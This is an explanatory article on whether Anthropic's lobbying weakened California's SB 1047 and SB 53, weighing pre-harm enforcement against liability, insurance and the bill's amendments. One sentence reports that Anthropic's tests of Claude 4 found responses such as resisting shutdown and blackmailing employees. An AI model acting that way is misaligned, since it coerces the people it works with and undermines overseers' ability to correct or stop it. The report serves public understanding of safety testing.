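# The criticism that Anthropic's advocacy weakened stronger AI safety bills

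## The bills, the company and the three claims in the criticism

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. For several years, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its policy staff have asked for legislation on AI while negotiating over what it should contain. Some AI safety advocates, people who work to prevent AI systems from causing disasters, think Anthropic has used its reputation as the safety-minded developer to obtain weaker laws than legislators would otherwise have written. The dispute began in California in 2024 over the bill SB 1047, continued in 2025 over its successor, SB 53, and reached Washington in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress.

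### Why advocates expected more of Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives his reasons for helping to found it. He argues that a careful company at the front of the field can pull its competitors towards safer practice, because engineers and customers reward it and the others then copy it. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Advocating "carefully for appropriate societal guardrails" is one part of the plan. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, but that a company in the lead also speeds up the field.

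Hashim (2026) makes the same point as an outsider in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Building frontier AI was supposed to give Anthropic influence in Washington, which it was supposed to use to argue for rules adequate to catastrophic risk. If so, the company's advocacy is part of the justification for building the models at all. This explains why a weak proposal from Anthropic upsets advocates much more than the same proposal from a competitor would.

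They also had more specific reasons for their expectations. In a July 2024 letter to the California Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) said that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation should supply them. A month later, in a letter to the governor, Anthropic (2024) warned that serious misuse of AI might be one to three years away, and that disclosure rules alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. When Republicans in Congress tried in June 2025 to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, Amodei opposed them in the New York Times (Quartz, *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*). In June 2026 the company asked Congress to leave state AI laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

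### What a company safety policy does

Anthropic had also written the first policy of the kind the California bills later required. In outline, its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, requires the company to decide in advance which abilities in a model would be dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and to test each new generation of models for them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must adopt stronger protections against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one.

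These policies were voluntary. A company could go without one or write a vague one, and, as Anthropic pointed out to the governor, nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about how well it followed its policy. SB 1047 would have required every large developer to have such a policy, called a "safety and security protocol" (SSP). SB 53 requires a "frontier AI framework", which is much the same document. The two sides therefore disagree about what should happen to a developer whose policy is poor, and neither objects to the policies themselves.

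### The people and the dates

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, had to sign or veto them. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organisation that helps draft it and campaigns for it. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) lists three sponsors for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research non-profit that studies catastrophic AI risk; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth-founded AI policy group now called Encode. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill.

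As the committee described it in June 2024, SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and, from 2028, pass an outside audit. They could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably serious harm. The state's attorney general would enforce the bill. SB 53 requires less. According to a summary that KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, published shortly before the bill passed, its main provisions require the biggest companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and give whistleblowers at those companies legal protection.

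The main dates follow. Those for SB 1047 come from Tech Policy Press's bill tracker and an encyclopedia entry on the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

- September 2023: Wiener puts forward SB 294, an "intent bill" that announces his plan to legislate on AI safety.
- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- 21 May 2024: the state Senate passes it by 32 votes to 1.
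- 23 July 2024: Anthropic sends its "support if amended" letter, which asks for substantial changes.
- 15 August 2024: the bill goes to the Assembly floor with major amendments, after talks with industry.
- 21 August 2024: Amodei writes to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", and adds that Anthropic is not certain of this.
- 28 and 29 August 2024: the Assembly passes the bill by 48 to 16, and the Senate approves the amended text by 30 to 9.
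- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes it.
- 8 September 2025: Anthropic endorses SB 53, the first large AI company to do so.
- Late September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 16 October 2026: Politico publishes Anthropic's draft federal bill, and safety advocates attack it within days.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes five principles for AI legislation, weeks before Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted.

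### Five legal terms

Most of the argument is about when the state may act against a developer and on what grounds. To illustrate the terms, suppose a developer releases a model without checking whether it will help a user make a nerve agent.

*Pre-harm enforcement* means that the state can sue, fine or restrain a developer for inadequate safety measures before any harm occurs. For example, the attorney general could learn of the missing test a week after the release and ask a court to fine the developer, even though nobody has made a nerve agent.

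*Outcome-based deterrence* lets the developer choose its safety measures and makes it liable if poor ones lead to a catastrophe. Under this approach, the attorney general cannot act on the missing test alone. If an attacker later kills people with the model's help, the developer pays for its share of the damage. The prospect of paying is meant to persuade the developer to run the test.

A *transparency-only law* requires developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and be truthful, but sets no standard of safety and adds no liability for harm. A developer complies even if its published plan openly leaves out nerve agents. If the developer promises a test in its plan and skips it, the state can fine it for a false statement. The state may impose that fine before anyone is hurt, but the fine is for dishonesty rather than thin precautions, so it is not pre-harm enforcement as defined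 above. Victims of an attack could still sue under ordinary negligence law, but the new statute would give them no extra help.

The *standard of care* is the level of caution a court expects of a party when deciding whether that party was negligent. After the attack, the court asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done. If most competitors tested whether their models could help someone make nerve agents, a developer that did not will struggle to defend itself. A law can make the court's question more specific by telling it to consider the quality of the developer's SSP.

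*Injunctive relief* is a court order that makes a party do or stop doing something. For example, a judge might order a developer to withdraw a model until the developer has tested it. Judges can issue such orders before or after harm occurs, so legislators can remove fines for poor precautions from a bill and still leave a good deal of pre-harm enforcement in it. The amended SB 1047 kept pre-harm injunctions, and Anthropic listed them among its remaining concerns.

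### Three claims that can come apart

Critics of Anthropic usually combine three claims into a single story: the company feared regulation, gutted a strong bill, and taught legislators to ask for less.

1. Dilution: Anthropic's requests removed strong provisions from SB 1047.
2. Lowered expectations: Anthropic's stance made weaker rules the starting point for later bills.
3. Motive: commercial interest drove Anthropic's positions.

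Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. Anthropic might have gotten an important provision removed because its staff believed the provision would backfire. It might have acted purely out of self-interest and changed nothing, because other opponents had already secured the same amendments. Wiener might have written a modest second bill because of Newsom's veto, regardless of what Anthropic had said about the first.

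Anthropic and others who defend its approach mainly reply that a workable law protects the public more than a strict bill that the governor vetoes. They add that nobody yet knows which safety measures work best, so a law that prescribes them too early may make the whole industry adopt the wrong ones.

Evidence on dilution has to come mostly from documents. Anthropic's July letter lists the changes it requested, and a reader can compare that list with the text of the bill before and after 15 August 2024. A match would show that Anthropic got what it asked for, but not that it caused the change, because others were also pressing for changes. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), in a letter of 19 August, acknowledged the amendments and still found "substantial problems" in the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also recorded in June, five weeks before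 Anthropic's letter, that Wiener had promised further work on the enforcement provisions. Because the claim is about weakening a strong bill, a deleted clause supports it only if that clause would have let the state prevent something that the surviving clauses could not.

The claim about lowered expectations is harder to test, because it concerns bills that nobody wrote. The best evidence would be a legislator or staff member who explained a weaker provision by pointing to Anthropic's objections. Without that, the claim would gain support if legislators in other states took SB 53 as a model and stopped at disclosure, and lose some if they went well past it. SB 53's limits may also reflect the findings of the working group on AI regulation that Newsom set up after the veto, since Wiener told KQED that he had designed the bill to fit them. Critics have since extended the claim to Congress,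 where Hashim fears that Anthropic's draft could shut out stronger federal rules for years.

The claim about motive draws the angriest language and has the least direct evidence. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, accused Anthropic's policy team of putting its business interests and its own political risk ahead of safety. Internal messages could settle the matter, but none are public. Outsiders can see only the company's conduct and spending, and the spending is consistent with more than one motive. Axios, in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and more in the first half of that year than in all of 2025. These figures don't show which clauses the lobbyists wanted.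 In February 2026 the company also gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). A sincere advocate of regulation would make that donation, but perhaps so would a company that wanted goodwill from legislators.

Anthropic's self-interest could also be non-commercial. *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, in Yeni Şafak, reported that the Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, suggested in October that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. That would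 explain some of the federal draft, but not the 2024 letters, which Anthropic wrote to a different government about a different bill.

Conduct over time is probably the better guide, since a company that wants strong rules should sometimes support rules that burden it. By the end of November, Bullock had become much harsher. He praised Amodei's five principles, but said that Anthropic's lobbying record was consistent with wanting as little democratic oversight as possible, and predicted that it would keep opposing strong bills. He also proposed a test that could prove him wrong, in which someone would write the federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and Anthropic would then say publicly whether it supports the bill. Common Dreams reprinted the proposal in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

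## Enforcement before harm and liability after it

Anthropic argued against SB 1047's enforcement provisions and asked for changes to them in a letter of 23 July 2024. Hank Dempsey, who led its policy work with state and local governments, sent the letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described the proposed change as a shift away from enforcement before harm and towards holding companies responsible for causing catastrophes. The claim that Anthropic diluted the bill rests largely on this request.

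### The argument of the July letter

Anthropic's argument began with the claim that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research". As evidence, it cited its own experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, which was less than a year old, and they found many ambiguities in it when they first applied it to a product launch.

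Anthropic concluded that the state could easily require the wrong thing. At the time, SB 1047 required developers to have a safety and security protocol with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. Developers also had to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written, and the state could sue for large penalties even if no one had been harmed. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have helped define the standards, and Anthropic objected that it had no firsthand experience of developing frontier models. If the agency chose the wrong standards, developers would have to do extra work that did nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

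Developers know their own models better than an agency would, the argument continues, and they learn from each release. So the state should leave the choice of precautions to them and hold them to the results. Anthropic proposed three rules:

1. A developer whose model costs more than $100 million to train must write and publish an SSP, but the state does not prescribe or enforce its contents.
2. Before any harm, the state polices only honesty and transparency. It makes sure that developers publish their SSPs and do not misrepresent how well they follow them.
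3. If a catastrophe happens, and a developer's SSP fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to it, the developer shares the liability, even if someone else misused the model.

Anthropic called the third rule "the core of the proposal" and compared AI models with laptops to explain it. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly don't hold the manufacturer liable, because it has no realistic way to prevent this. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so in Anthropic's view it has a duty to investigate how people might misuse the model catastrophically and to take reasonable measures to prevent such misuse. The amendment that put this into legal form required courts to consider the quality of the SSP when deciding whether a developer had exercised "reasonable care".

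Under the letter's proposal, a weak SSP would count against the developer in court after a catastrophe, even if the developer had published it and followed it faithfully. Critics are therefore wrong to treat the letter as a request only for disclosure. They have a stronger case when they say that Anthropic wanted to move most of the legal pressure on developers from before a disaster to after it.

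The detailed amendments also left the state somewhat more power than the three rules suggest. The state could have acted against a developer that failed to implement its SSP, as well as one that lied about it. It could also have acted against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety".

### Who knows enough to choose the precautions

The Harvard economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the state or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay in full for the harm, whether anyone would actually sue it, and what each system costs to administer. Anthropic's argument relies mostly on the first. Shavell also concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints in important respects,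 which is closer to the critics' view of frontier AI.

Anthropic was right that developers and researchers had not settled on best practices in 2024. But an official can recognise a very bad safety plan without a mature science, for example if the developer plans no test of whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent. Anthropic wrote in the July letter that its policy had proved an effective way of managing risk and a reasonable burden for any company able to train such a model. In 2025 Amodei told KQED that Anthropic's tests of Claude 4 had turned up responses such as resisting shutdown and blackmailing employees. He said the company had managed such testing while growing fast, so other large companies could too. These statements suggest that the state could have required some minimum without waiting for the science to mature.

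Anthropic's low opinion of the state's expertise also raises a difficulty for its own proposal. Without the Frontier Model Division, somebody would still have to decide whether an SSP was good enough, and under the third rule a court would do so after a catastrophe. A judge has no more experience of training frontier models than the division would have had, and has no technical staff.

One advantage of acting later, though, is that a court can look at a specific disaster and ask which missing precaution would have prevented it, while a regulator has to guess in advance. A regulator's mistake can also misdirect every developer at once, whereas a court's wrongs one developer and its victims.

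Developers probably do know the most about the risks, as Anthropic assumed, but this supports less than Anthropic concluded from it. A developer can know about a danger without having a reason to act on it or tell anyone. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047 quotes a June 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees said that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only weak obligations to share what they know about risks. If they are right, the state knows less partly because companies withhold information, and a law could change that.

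Anthropic also asked to limit the bill's whistleblower protections to reports of false statements or failures to comply with the SSP, because it feared that broader wording would lead to spurious reports and leaked trade secrets. With that change, the bill would have given no new protection to an employee who thought the SSP itself was dangerously weak.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability deters less when injurers might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Anthropic could fairly say that its proposal combined the two, since it required an SSP and attached liability to it. But the regulatory half contained no standard of safety, so the proposal's effect depended almost entirely on whether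 liability would work.

### Disasters that nobody can undo

Liability comes too late for people who have already died, and if AI killed everyone, as some safety advocates fear it could, no court would be left to hear the case. Advocates raised this objection to the letter as soon as it became public.

The objection is incomplete on its own. If the threat of a lawsuit made every developer take enough care, the disaster would never happen, so it would not matter that nobody could undo it.

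However, the threat of liability works only on developers who believe in the danger. Anthropic presented this as an attraction of its approach, writing that honest sceptics of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But most of the harm would fall on other people. An executive who considers AI-assisted bioweapons a fantasy will put the chance of being sued over one at about zero, and a higher penalty won't change his mind. Pre-harm enforcement lets the government act against his company before anyone is hurt.

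Such executives may be more common at leading AI developers than at others. Trout (2024) suggested in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, because they hold back least. Economists call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

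Irreversibility also limits how much developers can learn from experience. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies wrote, applied and revised their SSPs. Companies can learn a good deal that way from tests and small accidents, but revising an SSP can't undo a pandemic that the industry helped cause. Even Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, endorsed the general point, writing in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", according to a later California Assembly analysis.

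### Harm larger than a developer can pay

A developer may also believe in the danger and still find it unprofitable to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer is worth $50 billion, it cannot lose more than that, because once it is bankrupt the victims have nothing left to collect. Its expected liability is therefore 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million, which is one-twentieth of the expected harm.

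Lawyers call a party that cannot pay what it owes "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such a party behaves. Let *x* be what the party spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A party with assets *y* that must pay for any accident, and that cares only about its average financial result, minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. If *y* is less than *L*, it takes too little care, and if *y* is low enough, it takes none. It also engages in dangerous activities too readily. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because the utility has only $100 million to lose.

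Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, which Anthropic proposed, than under strict liability. A developer has a stronger reason to take reasonable care under negligence because it then pays nothing for the harm it causes, whereas under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, which is worth $500 million to society. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the developer's expected damages from $50 million to $25 million, so the developer will spend at most $25 million on it. Under negligence, it eliminates the expected damages, so the developer will spend up to $50 million. If the precaution cost $40 million, the developer would therefore take it under negligence, the form of liability that Anthropic proposed, but not under strict liability. The developer wouldn't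 take it under either rule if it cost $200 million, even though society would gain $500 million.

This calculation also assumes that the developer can tell in advance what a court will accept as reasonable care. If best practice is as uncertain as Anthropic said when it argued against regulators, the developer can't tell, and the extra incentive from the negligence rule becomes less clear. That weakens the liability Anthropic wanted in place of regulators.

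Some of the strongest supporters of AI liability accept that ordinary damages are not enough on their own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks liability should be the main instrument of AI governance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he holds that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. In Noema, he imagined an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts the company that made it. Beyond that point, he argued, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

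Whether a real developer is in this position depends on its finances and the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most he thought commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups plausibly could not. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, and OpenAI, at $300 billion, might have raised the money from investors, or the investors might have left. Both companies have grown a great deal since 2025.

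Trout, who works for an AI insurer, was surprised to conclude that a lack of assets is not the AI industry's main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on founders' overconfidence and on the race for market share, in which a company gains little from guarding against rare disasters.

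His finding weakens the critics' objection for mid-sized disasters. SB 1047 counted some kinds of damage as catastrophic once it reached $500 million, and a large developer could pay for many such disasters in full. But the finding does not weaken the objection for a trillion-dollar disaster, whose cost would exceed the net assets of even the four giants. His alternative explanation does not show that outcome-based deterrence would work either, because a company too busy racing to think about rare disasters will not think about being sued for them.

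Much therefore depends on whether smaller disasters happen before larger ones. If AI models first contribute to several billion-dollar accidents, developers will pay for them, and those that stay in business will have learned to be careful before anything worse happens. They will have had no such lesson if the first serious accident is also the enormous one. Nobody knows which is more likely, and people who expect AI capabilities to jump suddenly have the most reason to distrust Anthropic's approach.

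### Insurance and other remedies

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to make liability effective for harms that a developer couldn't pay for. Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. He explained for the Institute for Law & AI that courts would impose them in "near miss" cases, where a model causes harm that its developer can afford to compensate but that is associated with a much larger danger.

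In the earlier example, the developer escapes $950 billion of the trillion-dollar harm. At a 0.1% probability, that is roughly $950 million in expected harm it would never pay for. If a payable near miss has a 10% chance of happening, a court would have to add about $9.5 billion in damages to make up for this. A developer worth $50 billion can pay that, but if the near miss has only a 1% chance, the figure is about $95 billion and the developer is judgment-proof again. Weil acknowledges that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning first.

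Anthropic's July proposal contained nothing of this kind. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two main failings of current American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages. Anthropic's amendments would have clarified the negligence standard but left both failings in place. Weil's own framework combines strict liability, punitive damages and an insurance requirement that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which advertised a talk he gave that February. So a critic can share Anthropic's preference for liability and still find its version too weak.

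A duty to insure addresses the problem more directly. If a developer must buy cover for the whole harm, its premium should reflect the whole expected harm. In the example, that is $1 billion, compared with the $50 million the developer would otherwise have counted. Developers are unlikely to buy so much cover voluntarily, because 95% of the premium in the example would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell showed that a party concerned only with its average result would buy no cover at all.

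Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken the incentive for care when they can't. A developer with full cover and a fixed premium has little financial reason to be careful. An insurer therefore needs to know which safeguards reduce the risk, and in 2024 Anthropic's position was that nobody yet knew this with much confidence.

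Trout is more optimistic, based on the example of nuclear power. Insurers there also had few past accidents to learn from, so they modelled how accidents might happen and sent specialised engineers to inspect the plants. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of cover in the United States: ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest.

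Those sums are small beside the disasters that worry safety advocates. The two private layers together would pay for less than 2% of a trillion-dollar harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that a cap on what the nuclear industry must pay does not limit the damage. Insurers could not simply scale up, either. Trout put the entire surplus available to American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion, so a single trillion-dollar disaster would consume nearly all of it. He recommended compulsory insurance for AI developers but said it could not fully substitute for regulation.

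An insurer that inspects a developer and refuses cover until the developer improves its precautions is also doing much of what the state would have done under pre-harm enforcement. Somebody still has to judge precautions before an accident, but insurance gives that job to a company that loses money if it judges badly, which may well be better than giving it to an inexperienced agency.

Other remedies have drawbacks too. A minimum asset requirement, which Shavell considered, would shut out smaller developers, including some that could pay for the harm they would cause on average. Direct safety regulation doesn't depend on a developer's assets, but, as Anthropic argues, it is only as good as the regulator. Criminal penalties can deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for references to criminal penalties to be removed from SB 1047, arguing that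 they were not essential to the bill's aims.

Scholars disagree about how large a role liability should ultimately play. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung saw it mostly as a "gap-filler" until legislators set up proper regulation. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should be central because it makes developers answer for the risks they impose on others. Neither side defended the combination in Anthropic's letter, which relies mostly on liability without insurance or punitive damages to support it.

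### Imminent danger and the risk of fixing bad practice in place

Anthropic's amendments would have let the state act against imminent catastrophic risks. If officials had learned that a model was about to help someone release a pathogen, they could have acted before anyone died. Anthropic can therefore answer the crudest version of the charge, that it wanted the state to stand by until people died.

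The exception is narrower than it sounds, though. Anthropic did not define "imminent", and a poor SSP usually creates a danger whose timing is unknown. If a developer skips its bioweapons tests, an attack might come next week, in three years or never. A court could reasonably find such a danger serious but not imminent. The state would also have to learn of the danger in time, and most of the evidence would be inside the company.

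Anthropic also replied that bad rules can make people less safe. It compared SSPs to "wet clay" and warned that overly prescriptive rules risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices. This could happen if the law required a particular test. A developer would assign staff to it, and would probably keep them there even after researchers discovered that the test missed the abilities that matter. The developer would be complying with the law, but those staff would not be available for more useful work. Because this argument concerns safety as well as cost, even critics who care only about preventing catastrophes should take it seriously.

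The remark applies most strongly to tests that the state writes, but Anthropic made it about the bill's demand that developers describe their own testing precisely enough for outsiders to reproduce it. A developer that writes its own procedure can revise it. Publishing the details may help others find the flaws, and some advocates doubted that a company unable to describe a test precisely could carry it out reliably. Anthropic also objected that training can take several months and that a developer cannot list every test in full before training starts. This practical objection is harder to dismiss.

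### The principles in the August letter

In his letter to Newsom of 21 August 2024 about the amended bill, Amodei also set out how he thought governments should regulate frontier AI in general. He wrote that AI was advancing so fast that some regulation was urgent, but that this speed also meant methods of reducing the risk kept changing. Anthropic therefore favoured regulation that could adapt. A law might use outside auditors, shape incentives without dictating behaviour, or require a safety process without specifying its content.

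Amodei considered three elements essential: companies should be open about their safety practices, they should have incentives to make those practices effective, and the law should impose no more burden than was needed to reduce the risk. He wanted to limit the burden because people might otherwise come to associate AI safety with illogical rules.

The second element, "harder incentives", matters most for judging Anthropic's later conduct. Amodei wrote that these were important to add because openness alone would let companies declare very weak practices. He suggested stronger liability for catastrophes, the regulation of insurance, or a system of private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes, and for the last he linked to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. He did not insist on any particular mechanism, but he said a framework should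 roughly meet all three requirements. A transparency-only law is incomplete by that standard. This bears on Anthropic's endorsement a year later of SB 53, which added no liability for harm.

Amodei also wrote that prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". Counted from the date of the letter, that would be between August 2026 and August 2027.

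He also forecast that serious misuse might be one to three years away. If that forecast and his timetable were both right, the dangers could arrive before the rules. A new agency also needs time to hire people and learn its subject, so some advocates wanted to create one in 2024, before anyone knew exactly what it should require. Anthropic wanted to drop the proposed agency and revisit prescriptive rules later.

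Amodei thought national security risks might in theory be best handled in Washington, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, so he saw a case for California to go first. His forecasts were heavily hedged and don't bind Anthropic to support any particular bill. But they do set a date after which the company can no longer object to prescriptive rules simply by saying that the field is too young, and would have to explain which practices remain unsettled and why. Anthropic's draft federal bill became public about two months after the earlier end of Amodei's range.

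## How SB 1047 changed and how much of it was Anthropic's doing

Legislators had amended SB 1047 eight times before Anthropic wrote to them on 23 July 2024, according to the version history on Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* page. Wiener announced further amendments on 15 August, and both houses passed the bill two weeks later. The claim that Anthropic weakened the bill depends on what changed between the July and August texts.

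### The bill before and after the letter

The June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the earlier bill in detail, and Plural Policy summarises the 3 July version. The final text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Provision | June to early July 2024 | Anthropic's request, 23 July | As passed, late August |
|---|---|---|---|
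| Penalties before harm | Up to 10% of development cost, 30% for repeat violations; no harm needed | Only for failing to write, publish or implement an SSP, for false statements about it, or for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations; only after harm, or for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Injunctive relief | Only after harm, or for an imminent risk or threat; could include shutdown and deletion | The same narrow grounds as for penalties; secure storage instead of deletion | For any violation; no mention of shutdown or deletion |
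| Frontier Model Division | New body to review certifications and update the bill's thresholds | No division; the existing Government Operations Agency may raise the thresholds | No division; the agency updates thresholds, issues guidance and writes binding rules for audits |
| Safety standard | SSP must give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Developer decides what is in the SSP; courts weigh its quality after a catastrophe | "Reasonable care", with the quality of the SSP as one of four factors |
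| Perjury | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury | No criminal penalties | Signed statement of compliance; no perjury clause |
| Audits | Yearly from 2028 | No request | Yearly from 2026 |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Providers must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No such duty | Same duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for reports of any violation or unreasonable risk; covers contractors | Protection only for reports of false statements or breaches of the SSP; no duties for contractors | Same broad protection; lighter duties for contractors |
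| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

The letter contains fifteen requests, counting the minor ones. By a rough count, legislators granted six more or less in full and five in part, and refused four. But the requests differ greatly in importance. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a rule requiring developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices, and they did, but that rule had nothing to do with catastrophes. The changes to penalties and to the Frontier Model Division matter much more.

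In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained why the sponsors accepted the move from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". He pointed out that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. A developer that runs every known test and still can't tell whether its model is dangerous has probably taken reasonable care, but it can't honestly give reasonable assurance. The new standard was therefore easier for developers to meet, especially while the science was young. The bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever care the developer had taken.

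Removing the Frontier Model Division also weakened the bill. Calvin wrote that the division's three most important responsibilities went to the Government Operations Agency. But in the June version, the division would also have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, and charged fees to fund its work. The final bill sent the statements of compliance straight to the Attorney General and assigned nobody to advise on them. It kept a board with seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and expanded it from five members to nine, but the board's task was to approve the agency's regulations and guidance, and it had no role in individual cases.

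Other amendments made the bill stricter. Audits would start two years earlier, and auditors would have to follow binding regulations instead of guidance, though the agency had until January 2027 to write those regulations, a year after the first audits were due. Developers would have to publish their SSPs and audit reports, with redactions. The earlier bill had required them to send these documents to the division. Anthropic had asked for a public SSP but had not mentioned publishing audit reports.

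### What the state could do about a poor SSP

Suppose a developer has spent $200 million on computing power to train a model. The developer's SSP includes no test of whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. The developer follows the SSP faithfully and describes it honestly, and nobody has been harmed.

Under the June version, the Attorney General could sue for a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour (around $20 million here), without having to show that an attack was near. An order to halt the model was harder to get. According to the committee's analysis, injunctions were available only in response to harm or to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

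The final bill moved the condition about harm or imminent risk from injunctions to the penalty. The Attorney General could not fine the developer for not running the test, but could ask a court to order the developer to run it or to keep the model off the market until it did.

Under Anthropic's proposal, the Attorney General could have done neither unless the danger was imminent, because the developer had published its SSP, followed it and told the truth about it. Anthropic had asked legislators to give up pre-harm enforcement over the contents of SSPs, but the final bill kept a form of it. This is the strongest evidence in the bill's text against the claim that Anthropic gutted the bill.

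It is less clear how useful the remaining power was. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a standard he called high but reachable. The Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that a missing test created that kind of threat, and the developer would bring its own experts to argue otherwise.

An injunction also deters a developer less than a fine does. A company that expects a fine for a bad SSP has a reason to write a good one at the start. If the worst it expects is an order to improve the SSP, it can wait for the order and risk only legal costs and a delay.

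On the other hand, a fine of $20 million (10% of $200 million) would hardly trouble a company worth tens of billions, and a court order delaying a new model by three months could easily cost the company more. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher who publicly reviewed the amendments when they appeared, thought company lawyers would probably frighten most developers into complying anyway.

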